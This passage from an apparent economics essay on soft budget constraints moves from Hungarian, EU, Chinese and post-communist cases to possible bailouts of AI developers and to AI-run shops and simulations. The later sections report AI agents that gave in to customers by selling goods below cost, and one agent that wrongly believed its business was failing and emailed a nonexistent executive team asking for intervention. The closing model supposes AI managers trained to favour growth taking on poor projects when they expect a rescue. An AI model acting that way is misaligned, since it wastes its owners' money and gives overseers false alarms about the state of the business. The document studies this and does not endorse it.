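Reputation can support a threat without any conditions, if the backer cares enough about the future. In the worked example, liquidating one poor project costs the state 0.3, and deterring poor projects is worth 0.25 for each new project. Suppose one new project arrives each year, and the state values each year's gains at a fraction *d* of the previous year's. If one liquidation convinces all later managers, it is worthwhile as long as

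0.25*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 0.3,

or when *d* is at least about 0.55. A government that expects to be in power for decades could easily meet this condition, but a minister who expects to leave next year would not. Guo (2025), in *Optimal Transfer Mechanism for Municipal Soft Budget Constraints in Newfoundland*, derives a threshold of this type for a Canadian province and its towns, though only in theory.

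### Hungary's bankruptcy law

Governments can also take the decision away from whoever would be tempted to rescue a failing firm. Hungary tried this with an unusually severe law that took effect in January 1992. The managers of a firm with any debt more than 90 days overdue had to file for reorganization or liquidation within eight days, or they could be personally liable to the creditors.

The rule required the debtor's own managers to act, and they had a strong personal reason to do so. It did not depend on the state bank or the tax office, which had tolerated unpaid debts for years.

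In Hungary, more than 4,000 firms filed for reorganization in 1992, many of them in April, when the first deadline expired. The courts also received roughly 10,000 petitions for liquidation. For decades before that, firms had closed only when officials ordered it. Schaffer found that bank lending also became stricter that year.

The law also did not distinguish between a firm that had lost money for a decade and a sound firm that missed a payment because its own customers had not paid. At first, every creditor had to consent to a reorganization plan, so a single supplier could block one. There were too few judges and liquidators for so many cases, and some firms spent years in proceedings while their equipment lost value.

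Parliament abolished the automatic trigger in 1993. A law can therefore bind a ministry or a bank more firmly than it binds a legislature, which can repeal it when closures become too painful. At about the same time, the government was buying bad loans from the banks, so budget constraints stayed soft for the banks while they hardened for many firms.

### Rules that an outside body enforces

A government that might change its own law can give the decision to a body it does not control. Members of the European Union have done this with rescue aid, and must ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for permission to help a failing firm. Under the "one time, last time" rule, the Commission normally allows rescue or restructuring aid to the same firm only once in ten years. The firm also needs a credible plan to become viable, and it usually has to sell some of its business or bear part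 of the cost. If a government pays without permission, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest.

Commission officials do not need the votes of a failing firm's workers, and they hear from foreign competitors that would suffer from the aid, so they should find it easier to refuse aid than a national minister would. The rule also targets repeated rescues, which soften budget constraints more than a single rescue does.

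EU state aid rules can be decisive, as they were for Malév, Hungary's state-owned airline. The government supported it between 2007 and 2010, and in January 2012 the European Commission ruled that the aid was illegal and ordered Hungary to recover it. Suppliers began to demand payment in advance, and the airline stopped flying in early February. Its years of losses were already a reason to close it, so the ruling mainly determined the timing.

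When a ban on state rescues takes years to enforce, managers can rely on a rescue in the meantime. The Italian government lent Alitalia 900 million euros in 2017, and the European Commission did not declare the loan illegal until September 2021, about a month before the airline stopped flying. The Commission also decided that ITA, the new state-owned airline that took over part of Alitalia's business, did not have to repay the loan.

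The rules also allow for exceptional circumstances, and the Commission relaxed them considerably for banks after 2008 and for many other firms during the Covid-19 pandemic. This was probably sensible, since a ban on all second rescues would close some firms worth saving. But firms can still expect help in a crisis that hits everybody at once, and may prepare less carefully for one.

### Privatization and harder budgets after communism

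Selling a firm should harden its budget constraint if politicians find it expensive to buy favours from private owners. Eastern European countries sold thousands of firms in the 1990s, which gave economists many cases to study. But governments also cut subsidies, freed prices and opened their borders to imports in those years, so it is hard to attribute the results to the sales or to any other single change.

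*The Limits of Discipline*, a 2000 paper by Roman Frydman and colleagues, compared mid-sized state-owned and privatized firms in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. State firms were a worse credit risk, partly because their sales did worse and partly because they were less willing to pay their debts. Most of the unpaid debt was owed to state creditors, such as tax offices. The paper concluded that financial discipline alone could not correct the weaknesses of state ownership.

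A government may not be able to simply harden the budgets of the firms it keeps. If those firms are badly run for other reasons, strict enforcement will close many of them, and the government may tolerate arrears to avoid that. A study that compares them with the firms it sold has to separate the effect of private ownership from differences that existed before the sales, because buyers may have picked the better firms.

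Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell's 2002 review of restructuring in transition economies drew on 31 studies of how firms responded to harder or softer budgets. It found that harder budgets generally went with more restructuring and better performance. The agreement among the studies is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a flaw they all share.

Wendy Carlin and her co-authors, who had surveyed about 3,300 firms in 25 transition countries, noted that poor performance may lead to rescue as well as result from it. The same problem arises with the Indian state firms. A convincing study needs a change in support unrelated to the firm's performance, and such changes are rare.

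Evidence from Poland suggests that harder budgets can improve how state firms operate even before they are sold. In 1990 the government freed most prices, cut subsidies sharply and exposed firms to imports. In a 1993 study, Brian Pinto, Marek Belka and Stefan Krajewski tracked 75 large state manufacturers over the next two years. Many of these firms cut their workforces, used materials and energy more economically and looked for new markets while the state still owned them. Banks also became stricter with weak firms, which had less reason to expect a government rescue.

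These results match what Bertero and Rondi found in Italy. They are good evidence that state firms respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that ownership makes no difference, because Polish managers expected their firms to be sold, and a manager who hoped to keep his job under a new owner had reason to impress buyers. If the government had announced that it would own the firms forever, the same budget cuts might have produced less effort and more lobbying.

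### China closes its small firms

China's government made the threat of closure believable for some of its firms by carrying it out. In the late 1990s it adopted the slogan "grasp the large, let go of the small". Local governments closed or sold most of their small state firms, while the central government reorganized large ones as corporations and merged many of them into industrial groups under its control.

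Hsieh and Song's 2015 study followed these firms from 1998 to 2007. The ones that closed were smaller than the survivors and produced less per worker and per unit of capital. In Hungary in the 1970s, by contrast, the firms that officials closed or merged were often more profitable than those they kept. The surviving state firms caught up with private ones in output per worker but not per unit of capital. Hsieh and Song estimated that the whole reform, including the new firms the state created, accounted for about 20% of the growth in manufacturing productivity over the period.

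The reform may have disciplined decisions about jobs more than decisions about investment, which would explain the remaining gap in capital productivity. Large state firms dismissed surplus workers but could still borrow cheaply. Their managers had also watched the government close small firms and merge large ones, and could reasonably conclude that size was the best protection. The government has to let a large firm fail at some point if it wants every firm to fear closure, but no state firm defaulted on its domestic bonds until 2015.

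State firms laid off tens of millions of workers in these years. To limit the unrest, the government set up re-employment centres that paid many of them a living allowance for up to three years. Paying workers directly makes a closure less damaging, so the threat to close a firm becomes more believable. Any government can do this without giving up control of its firms. But the allowances were low, some workers never received them, and many never found a comparable job.

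### What strict budgets cost

A hard budget constraint may not always be best, because an organization that expects no help can work too hard to avoid trouble. Besfamille and Lockwood (2008), in *Bailouts in Federations*, model this with regions that can avoid needing a bailout by making a costly effort.

Suppose a region is building a hospital worth 100 million to its residents, and there is a 10% chance that it will run out of money with 20 million still to pay. Without a rescue, the region would lose the hospital, so it is willing to spend up to 10 million to remove the risk. With a rescue, the country would pay 20 million one time in ten, or 2 million on average. Any precaution that costs between 2 and 10 million therefore makes sense to a region that expects no rescue but wastes money for the country. A region certain of a free rescue has the opposite problem and takes no precautions.

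Dispersed lenders also close sound projects that take a long time to pay off. Dewatripont and Maskin add such projects to their model. A capable manager can choose between a quick project and a slow one that is much more profitable, while an incapable manager has only a slow, poor project. After the first stage, the lender cannot tell the two slow projects apart.

Suppose a quick project costs 1 and returns 1.4, a slow good one costs 2 and returns 3, and a slow poor one costs 2 and returns 1.1 after the cost of monitoring. Suppose also that 90% of managers are capable. If lenders will refinance projects, capable managers choose slow good projects and the others take slow poor ones, so the average gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. If lenders refuse to refinance, capable managers choose quick projects and the others stay away, so the average gain is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. With these figures, strict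 lenders do better only if fewer than 60% of managers are capable.

The economy may be stuck with strict lenders even when patient ones would be better. If lenders believe that any unfinished project is probably poor, they close it. Capable managers then avoid slow projects, so the remaining unfinished projects are poor and the lenders' belief is correct. This can happen in the model no matter how many capable managers there are.

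Dewatripont and Maskin used this result to interpret the difference between patient bank lending in Germany and Japan and shorter-term finance in Britain and the United States. Patient lending can easily become soft, as Japan's later experience shows. After Japanese property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, the country's banks spent years renewing loans to firms that had little prospect of repaying them. A rule strict enough to stop such lending would often stop patient lending too.

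## Whether AI developers can count on being rescued

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could back a business that AI systems operate by covering its losses, but only as long as their own funding lasts. How much such a business can count on rescue therefore depends partly on whether anyone would rescue the developer, just as a Chinese financing vehicle may rely on a city that itself relies on Beijing. People still run the developers, so Kornai's tests apply to them as they would to a steelworks.

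The survival test is inconclusive so far because no leading developer has come close to closing. Builder.ai, a smaller London company that sold AI tools for making apps, became insolvent in 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. Its shareholders included Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, but neither rescued it.

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when he expected yearly revenue to reach only a little over $20 billion. Under the growth test, that gap suggests a soft budget constraint, but investors who expect large profits later will also fund a young company like this, and an outsider cannot easily tell which explanation is right. Most of the eight signs of softness listed earlier appear only when a firm is failing, so the evidence is mainly what officials have said, what suppliers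 have promised and what lenders charge.

### The backstop that OpenAI disowned

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments would help finance its data centres. She spoke of a federal "backstop", or guarantee, which would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same equipment. Guarantees have this effect, as in the earlier example of the lender who expected the state to repay him.

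Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that using the word had muddied her point. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on the work. He acknowledged having discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. In October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. That credit would be a subsidy rather than a rescue, because every builder would receive it whether or not it was losing money.

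David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout on the same day as Altman's statement. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, so if one failed, others would replace it. That reason makes his refusal more believable.

Later that month, however, Sacks cited a newspaper report that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. He was not proposing a rescue, but an official who believes this would find it hard to refuse help if the whole industry were failing, because all five developers might be too weak to replace one another.

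### What a public stake would change

By mid-2026 the debate had moved from guarantees to public ownership. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that Fortune (2026) described as a one-time 50% equity tax on AI companies. Tom's Hardware reported his office's estimate that the public fund receiving the shares would be worth $7 trillion, enough for a yearly dividend of $1,000 per American. President Trump told reporters that month that public ownership would be "a beautiful thing", but he preferred voluntary stakes.

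OpenAI's own proposal was much smaller. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Under the proposal, Google, Meta and Anthropic would give similar stakes, but none had indicated it would take part. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. At the end of October, Townhall's opinion article *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) still referred only to an offer that the administration had considered.

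According to the article, a government would be unlikely to let a business fail if it owned part of it. The financial case for this is weak if the stake is 5%. Suppose a developer needs 60 billion to survive and would be worth 400 billion afterwards. The government's stake would be worth 20 billion, so it would lose 40 billion by paying for the rescue to protect its shares. The shares alone would justify the payment only if the rescued company were worth at least 1.2 trillion, and private investors would normally be glad to invest the 60 billion themselves in that case.

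The Mongolian survey also suggests that small stakes matter little, since directors expected hardly more help where the state held a minority than where it held nothing. A stake could still matter politically if the government put AI shares into millions of citizens' savings accounts, because those citizens would see the loss when a developer failed. A stake might also soften a developer's budget constraint without any payment, because it would give the government a financial incentive to help these companies grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out.

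In August 2025 the administration took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, which had lost almost $19 billion the year before. The stake cost $8.9 billion, most of which the previous administration had already awarded to Intel as grants. The deal is stronger evidence than speeches that Washington will put money into a weak firm it considers strategically important, although it did not cover past losses.

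### A refusal that would not bind

In late October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, tried to commit Congress in advance to not rescuing AI companies. Their draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the House oppose emergency lending, capital injections, debt guarantees or any other special help for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms that had lent to them. The AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and the government would support workers and others harmed by the collapse.

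The draft's refusal to rescue lenders as well as AI developers fits the theory well. Korea's chaebols could overbuild because their banks expected help, so refusing help only to the developers would leave their lenders free to lend carelessly. The draft's direct help for workers also fits well, because it makes a threat of closure more believable, as China's re-employment centres did.

*Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) calls the resolution nonbinding, however. Even if the House passed it, a later Congress could reaffirm it and still vote for a rescue. It would mainly make a change of mind embarrassing. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress to get every member's position on record. Democrats won both chambers in November. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a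 Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reported that Senator Schiff then planned a similar resolution for the Senate.

Existing law is a firmer obstacle. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency powers to save a single company or lend to an insolvent one. With the Treasury's approval, the central bank can still open a programme for many borrowers at once, as it did in 2020 when it bought large companies' bonds. So the law makes it harder to rescue one developer than to support a whole market in trouble.

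### The sell-off of November 2026

Technology shares fell sharply a few weeks after the resolution, though the fall did not test the government's promises. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, resigned on 12 November. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 20 November its shares fell another 14% after reports that regulators were investigating its accounts. *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (IANS, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology shares, had its worst week since March 2020.

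The federal government apparently gave no developer a guarantee or rescue during the sell-off. A fall in share prices does not make one necessary, because shareholders bear the loss and the company keeps its cash. A company also does not need government money if it can still raise money from investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public that same week, and they closed 17% above the offer price on Thursday before falling 8% on Friday.

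President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to bring Huang back, and the directors had done so by 23 November. This was not a rescue in Kornai's sense, because Trump was not covering a deficit. But lenders may reasonably conclude that a president who cares who runs Nvidia would also care whether it survived.

Some critics think the rescue has already begun in less visible forms. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply a law professor's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. They count a bill on building permits as covert help for AI companies, along with a White House request in November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Two months before that request, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had refused to make the government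 a "liability shield" for AI developers, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

Looser rules can be a form of rescue, as they were for insolvent American thrifts in the 1980s. But a faster permit for a data centre helps profitable companies as much as failing ones. Such favours would be a sign of a soft budget constraint if officials granted them to developers because they were losing money and withheld them from the rest.

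### When a supplier pays its customer

The companies that sell to developers may be a more immediate source of help. In supplier financing, a seller lends to, invests in or guarantees the debts of its customers so that they can buy more. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia warned in its next quarterly filing that the two might never sign a final agreement. It eventually put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in early 2026, so developers cannot count on receiving the full amount that a supplier announces.

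Other promises are contracts. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, disclosed in a September 2025 filing that until April 2032 Nvidia must buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Google guaranteed about $3.2 billion of the rent Fluidstack, another computing company, owed the data centre owner TeraWulf. As part of the deal, TeraWulf gave Google the right to acquire about 14% of its shares.

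These contracts resemble insurance more than a soft budget constraint. They state in advance what the supplier will pay and when, and Google received something of value for its guarantee. An ordinary investment in a customer is not a rescue either. A supplier becomes a backer in Kornai's sense when the customer expects it to cover later losses beyond what the contract requires.

A chip maker has an unusual reason to rescue an AI developer that buys its chips. Suppose the developer needs 10 billion to keep going and would spend 8 billion of it on chips that cost the chip maker 2 billion to make. The chip maker pays out 10 billion but earns a profit of 6 billion on the chips, so the rescue costs it a net 4 billion. It gains if it expects to get more than 4 billion back from the developer later, whereas a bank would need to recover the full 10 billion. A chip maker that already owns shares in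 the developer has a further reason to pay.

If other customers would have bought the same chips, however, the supplier earns the 6 billion anyway, and the rescue costs it the full 10. Chip makers are therefore most tempted to support customers when demand is weak. That is also when many customers need help at once and the chip makers' own profits are falling. Around 2000, the American equipment maker Lucent had promised roughly $8 billion in financing to telephone companies that bought its products. When many of them failed, Lucent lost heavily and nearly collapsed.

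Supplier financing can thus soften the budget constraint of one struggling developer far more easily than that of the whole industry. It also ties companies together, much as guaranteeing one another's loans tied Korean subsidiaries together. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Margaret Brennan noted that people sometimes call Nvidia the central bank of AI and asked Bessent whether trouble there could spread. He said no, because Nvidia was still very profitable and demand for its chips was almost unlimited. But if profits or demand fall, Nvidia cannot create money as a central bank can.

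### One failure or many

One reason to expect a federal rescue is the strategic value of AI developers. Bessent said in November that American developers "are our shield" against foreign AI and must keep their lead over China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Another reason is that so many other companies and investors depend on the boom. According to the recitals in the draft resolution, AI-related companies hold trillions of dollars in debt, and ten or fewer giant ones are worth more than $27 trillion. Its sponsors chose those figures to raise alarm, and much of that value belongs to companies with large profits from other businesses. Still, a fall on that scale would cut household wealth and construction at the same time.

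A developer's strategic value gives the government a reason to keep its models, engineers and data centres in use, but not necessarily to save its investors. The government could buy what its armed forces need from a surviving rival. It could also use public money to take the developer through bankruptcy, as it did with General Motors in 2009. The carmaker kept operating, but its old shareholders lost almost everything and its chief executive lost his job. Investors who expect that kind of rescue still have good reason to be careful.

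Official refusals are some evidence against a rescue, though weaker than their number suggests. Quartz observed that the White House and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who agree on little else, had both ruled out bailing out AI giants. A politician who broke such a promise would lose support among voters. But in September 2008 federal officials, wanting to appear firm, let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. The next day, having seen the damage one failure could do, they lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

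Jason Furman, an economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, offers a better reason to expect no rescue, which is that AI companies are not banks. Depositors can demand their money from a bank at any moment, so a rumour can ruin a sound bank within days and leave people unable to pay their bills. OpenAI has no depositors, and if it went bankrupt, a court could keep its data centres running while creditors negotiated. Other developers could also take on many of its users.

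Furman's point applies to the developers but not necessarily to their lenders. If banks, insurers and pension funds have lent to data centres, a collapse could hurt institutions that governments usually protect. Officials could then rescue the lenders and let the developers fail. This might do little to reduce overinvestment, since lenders who expect a rescue would finance bad data centres anyway.

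The developers' finances are also stronger than talk of bailouts implies. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million, about 4% of revenue, according to the October article in Townhall. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss came from non-cash accounting charges. A company in this position could probably break even by training fewer new models. OpenAI's situation may be harder because of its long-term commitments, and even a fast-growing developer might be unable to meet such commitments if sales stalled.

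The largest builders, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have traditionally paid for data centres mostly out of profits from advertising, shopping and cloud computing. They therefore pass Kornai's growth test better than the developers do, but that advantage is shrinking. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, had turned negative by October 2026. Its shares plunged, as one would expect if shareholders thought they would bear the losses.

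Lenders have also charged for risk. CoreWeave paid 9.25% on bonds it sold in May 2025, about five percentage points more than the US government paid to borrow for a similar period. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would not have asked for so much. However, we can't tell from the premium alone how likely they thought a rescue was. Lenders who expect to lose half their money if a company fails need a premium of about five points if they see a 10% chance of failure in a year. They need the same premium if they see a 20% chance of failure and a 50% chance of rescue if it fails. Geng and Pan could compare Chinese state firms with similar private ones, but American AI companies have no obvious comparison group.

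The managers of an American AI developer would be rash to expect federal money if their company failed alone, because rivals could replace it, the law makes a one-company rescue difficult, and both parties have promised to refuse one. They would have more reason to expect help if the whole industry collapsed, since that would remove the rivals and threaten lenders all at once. This difference could distort investment. A developer that expects help only in a general crisis has some reason to borrow as its competitors do and make the same bets, so that if it fails, they will probably fail too.

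### Saudi Arabia's explicit backer

Some AI programmes have state backing from the start. Saudi Arabia set up the AI company Humain in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the company and the fund. Humain plans to build about 6,000 megawatts of data centres by 2034. It develops its own models and rents computing power to foreign companies, including the American developer xAI.

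Humain's managers know that the crown prince could cover a loss, but not whether he would. Their budget constraint is soft only if they expect the fund to make up the difference when they overspend or lose customers. They have more reason to expect this than OpenAI's managers do, because the crown prince wants AI capacity for reasons besides profit and doesn't need a legislature's consent to pay for it.

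An explicit backer can also lose patience or run short of money, as the fund's record shows. It wrote down the value of its giant construction projects by about $8 billion at the end of 2024, and planners have since scaled back The Line, a desert city that the crown prince had championed. Low oil prices had reduced what the kingdom could spend. If Humain builds too much, it will be hard to tell whether it did so because it expected a rescue, since the ruler who would decide on one also wanted the project in the first place. The same was true of the Katowice steelworks and the Dos Bocas refinery.

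## Whether AI-run organizations could escape budget discipline

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most operating and spending decisions, whoever owns it. Existing examples are shops, vending machines, a café and simulations. Human owners set their budgets and can close them at any time. There appears to be no documented case of a backer rescuing an AI-run organization from financial failure, so these trials provide only partial evidence, and the rest of the answer has to come from theory.

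### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model worked as an agent, pursuing its task over many steps with tools such as web search and messaging. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The agent was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

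*Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* (da Costa) puts the shop's loss at $200 of its starting $1,000. The steepest drop came when the agent bought metal cubes that employees had requested and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. These mistakes don't look like those of a manager counting on a bailout.

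Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes a better-run business. Newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, had better tools and had to check costs before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare. But Anthropic had the agent open machines in New York and London before the agent could reliably profit from even its most popular items.

The business therefore failed Kornai's growth test, since its expansion did not depend on its earnings. But the wish to expand came from employees in other offices, who wanted a machine too, and Anthropic could easily afford the losses.

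### Simulated firms that are allowed to fail

*Vending-Bench*, an earlier Andon Labs simulation, had a stricter rule (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate, and the run ended early if the agent could not pay that fee for ten days in a row. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476.

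These results are now old. A second version runs for a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2* lists a self-reported score of about 8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. *AutoVend* (2026) names several newer simulations, including a supermarket and groups of online stores.

Such simulations impose a hard budget constraint by design. They measure how well an agent manages when no help is available, not whether it would invest differently if it expected help. *AutoVend* also points out that one can learn little from a final result about why an agent did well or badly.

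In one failed run of the first version, the agent mistakenly thought its stock had arrived, then wrongly concluded that the business was about to fail. It emailed a nonexistent executive team, "seeking executive intervention", although nobody had told it that it had a backer. It later announced that it was closing, with almost all of its starting money intact. A single confused run from an outdated model is weak evidence of a general habit, but it shows that an agent's belief about rescue, like a manager's, can be wrong.

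### Shops with real rent to pay

By August 2025 Andon Labs had placed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), no AI agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff stepped in regularly.

One agent came close to ruin by selling everything for $1, including special orders. Customers ordered tungsten cubes and a Tesla Cybertruck. When a customer asked whether this was sustainable, the agent calculated that it owed goods costing about $493,000 and had taken in $40. It asked Andon Labs whether to change the orders to avoid insolvency, and eventually cancelled them. This is the closest any agent in the trials came to requesting a rescue, but it asked only for advice. Andon Labs did not pay to fill the orders, and the customers, who were mostly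 playing, lost their bargains.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 with instructions to make a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the founders did not expect the shop to make much money. Andon Labs employs the human staff and guarantees their pay.

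Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had a little over $60,000 of its budget left and had taken in about $20,000. Running the AI had cost roughly another $20,000, which Andon Labs owed to Anthropic. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. Entrepreneur's larger figure may include the AI bill, or someone may have confused the money left with the money lost.

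Andon Market could soon provide a real test of a budget constraint. If it keeps using up about $8,000 a month, its money will run out in spring 2027, roughly two years before the lease ends. Start-up costs may have inflated that rate, but the shop has been taking in only about $130 a day, and Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The founders plan to continue for the full three years. Unless sales improve a great deal, they will have to put in more money or change the plan.

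Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that spring, with an agent called Mona as manager. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison 2026). By November the café still made no profit. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food because some had gone to waste over the summer, and customers who wanted lunch left. Investment hunger would instead have pushed the agent towards a larger menu or a second café.

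A self-funding agent pays for its computing from its earnings. The developer Sigil Wen released an open-source version called Automaton in February 2026. It holds digital money, switches to cheaper models as its balance falls, and stops when the balance reaches zero. In principle this is as hard a budget constraint as any, but it binds only if nobody sends the agent more money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal because he found it interesting. The money was a gift and did not cover a deficit, but an agent that had received one such gift might reasonably treat another as possible.

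### What trials with human owners can show

These trials show that agents can find suppliers, hire staff and keep a business open, but also that they misjudge prices and forget things. The trials provide very little evidence about soft budget constraints. To study those, a researcher would need to know whether an agent invested more because it expected someone to cover its losses.

The owners' purposes also make losses harder to interpret. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) explains that Andon Labs wants to learn what AI managers can handle rather than make retail profits. Petersson, one of its founders, told a podcast, "The parts where it does not work, that is fine." A loss that the owner has planned for and learns from is a research cost, much like a city's payment for a night bus. It is a sign of a soft budget constraint if the owner raises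 the budget whenever losses grow.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by running the same agent many times in a simulation, telling it in some runs that the owner will cover a deficit and in others that the owner will not, and comparing how much it orders and how many new machines it asks for. They could not have done this with Hungarian directors, whose expectations had formed over their careers. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has already replayed one of Luna's personnel decisions with seven leading models, so the method is practical. The main weakness is that an agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

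### Why a backer might keep paying

If AI-run organizations grow large enough for their losses to matter, the developer or state behind one would have some familiar reasons to rescue it and at least one new reason.

The owner of an AI-run business has a new reason to keep funding it at a loss, because years of operation produce records of negotiations, mistakes and customers' reactions that can be used to train the next model. Suppose a developer has spent 10 million on an AI-run delivery company that needs another 10 million. The company will return 8 million in cash if it continues, and the developer will recover 1 million if it closes now. On cash alone, the developer would close it. But if the records from continuing are worth another 4 million, the developer gains 2 million by continuing and only 1 million by closing, so it keeps funding the company. The whole project still costs 20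 million and returns only 12 million, including the value of the data. This is the Dewatripont–Maskin model with data added to the return.

Gathering data can also serve as an excuse for losses, as policy burdens do. If a business meant to generate knowledge loses 30 million, its managers, human or AI, can attribute most of the loss to learning, and the developer may be unable to say how much the learning should have cost.

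Prestige can matter even when little money is at stake. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) suggests that Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it. That is a harsh judgment, but a developer that sells AI managers would dislike headlines about one going bankrupt. So would a government that had presented an AI-run company as a national achievement, just as Poland's leaders would have disliked closing the Katowice steelworks.

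The strongest reason an AI-run organization could escape budget discipline is probably that people depend on its services. If an AI-run company schedules a region's ambulances or manages its power grid, closing it will hurt people who had no part in its losses. This harm is the outside effect in the model, and it grows as former employees of the human-run service forget how to do the work or move away.

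Saving jobs is one of the most common reasons governments rescue companies, but AI-run organizations would have few jobs to save. Few people would protest the closure of a company with five employees. For this reason alone, a government might find it easier to close an AI-run steel trader than a steelworks with the same losses.

### How the help could arrive

A developer can help a business without sending it money by giving it free computing time, since computing is often the largest cost. At Character.AI, a human-run chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, computing made up most of the $18.5 million in monthly expenses, according to BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?*. Free computing time from a parent would cover most of such a company's deficit, and the company's accounts would show lower costs and no subsidy.

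Andon Market is a small example of this. Its AI bill was about as large as its revenue. The shop appears to have lost about $40,000 if Andon Labs pays that bill, and closer to $60,000 if the shop has to pay it.

Other ways of supporting an AI-run organization resemble those that ministries used with state-owned enterprises. A parent company can sell staff time or software to its subsidiary below cost, or lend it money and later write off the loan. A state can award the subsidiary a contract and raise the price each year to match its costs. Such help counts as a rescue only if the terms improve because the business is losing money.

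### What an AI manager has at stake

In the Dewatripont–Maskin model, a manager who gains *Bp* from a refinanced project and *BL* from a liquidated one proposes a poor project when

*s* ≥ −*BL* / (*Bp* − *BL*).

Applying this to AI managers is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it. *Bp* and *BL* can stand for how strongly an AI system's training and instructions push it towards an outcome or away from it, so the inference does not require the system to feel anything. The table compares the human manager from the earlier worked example with three possible AI managers.

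| Manager | *Bp* | *BL* | Softness at which it proposes a poor project | Gain from rescue once in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the earlier example | 0.2 | −0.1 | One third or more | 0.3 |
| AI that favours growth and is indifferent to closure | 0.2 | 0 | Any chance of rescue | 0.2 |
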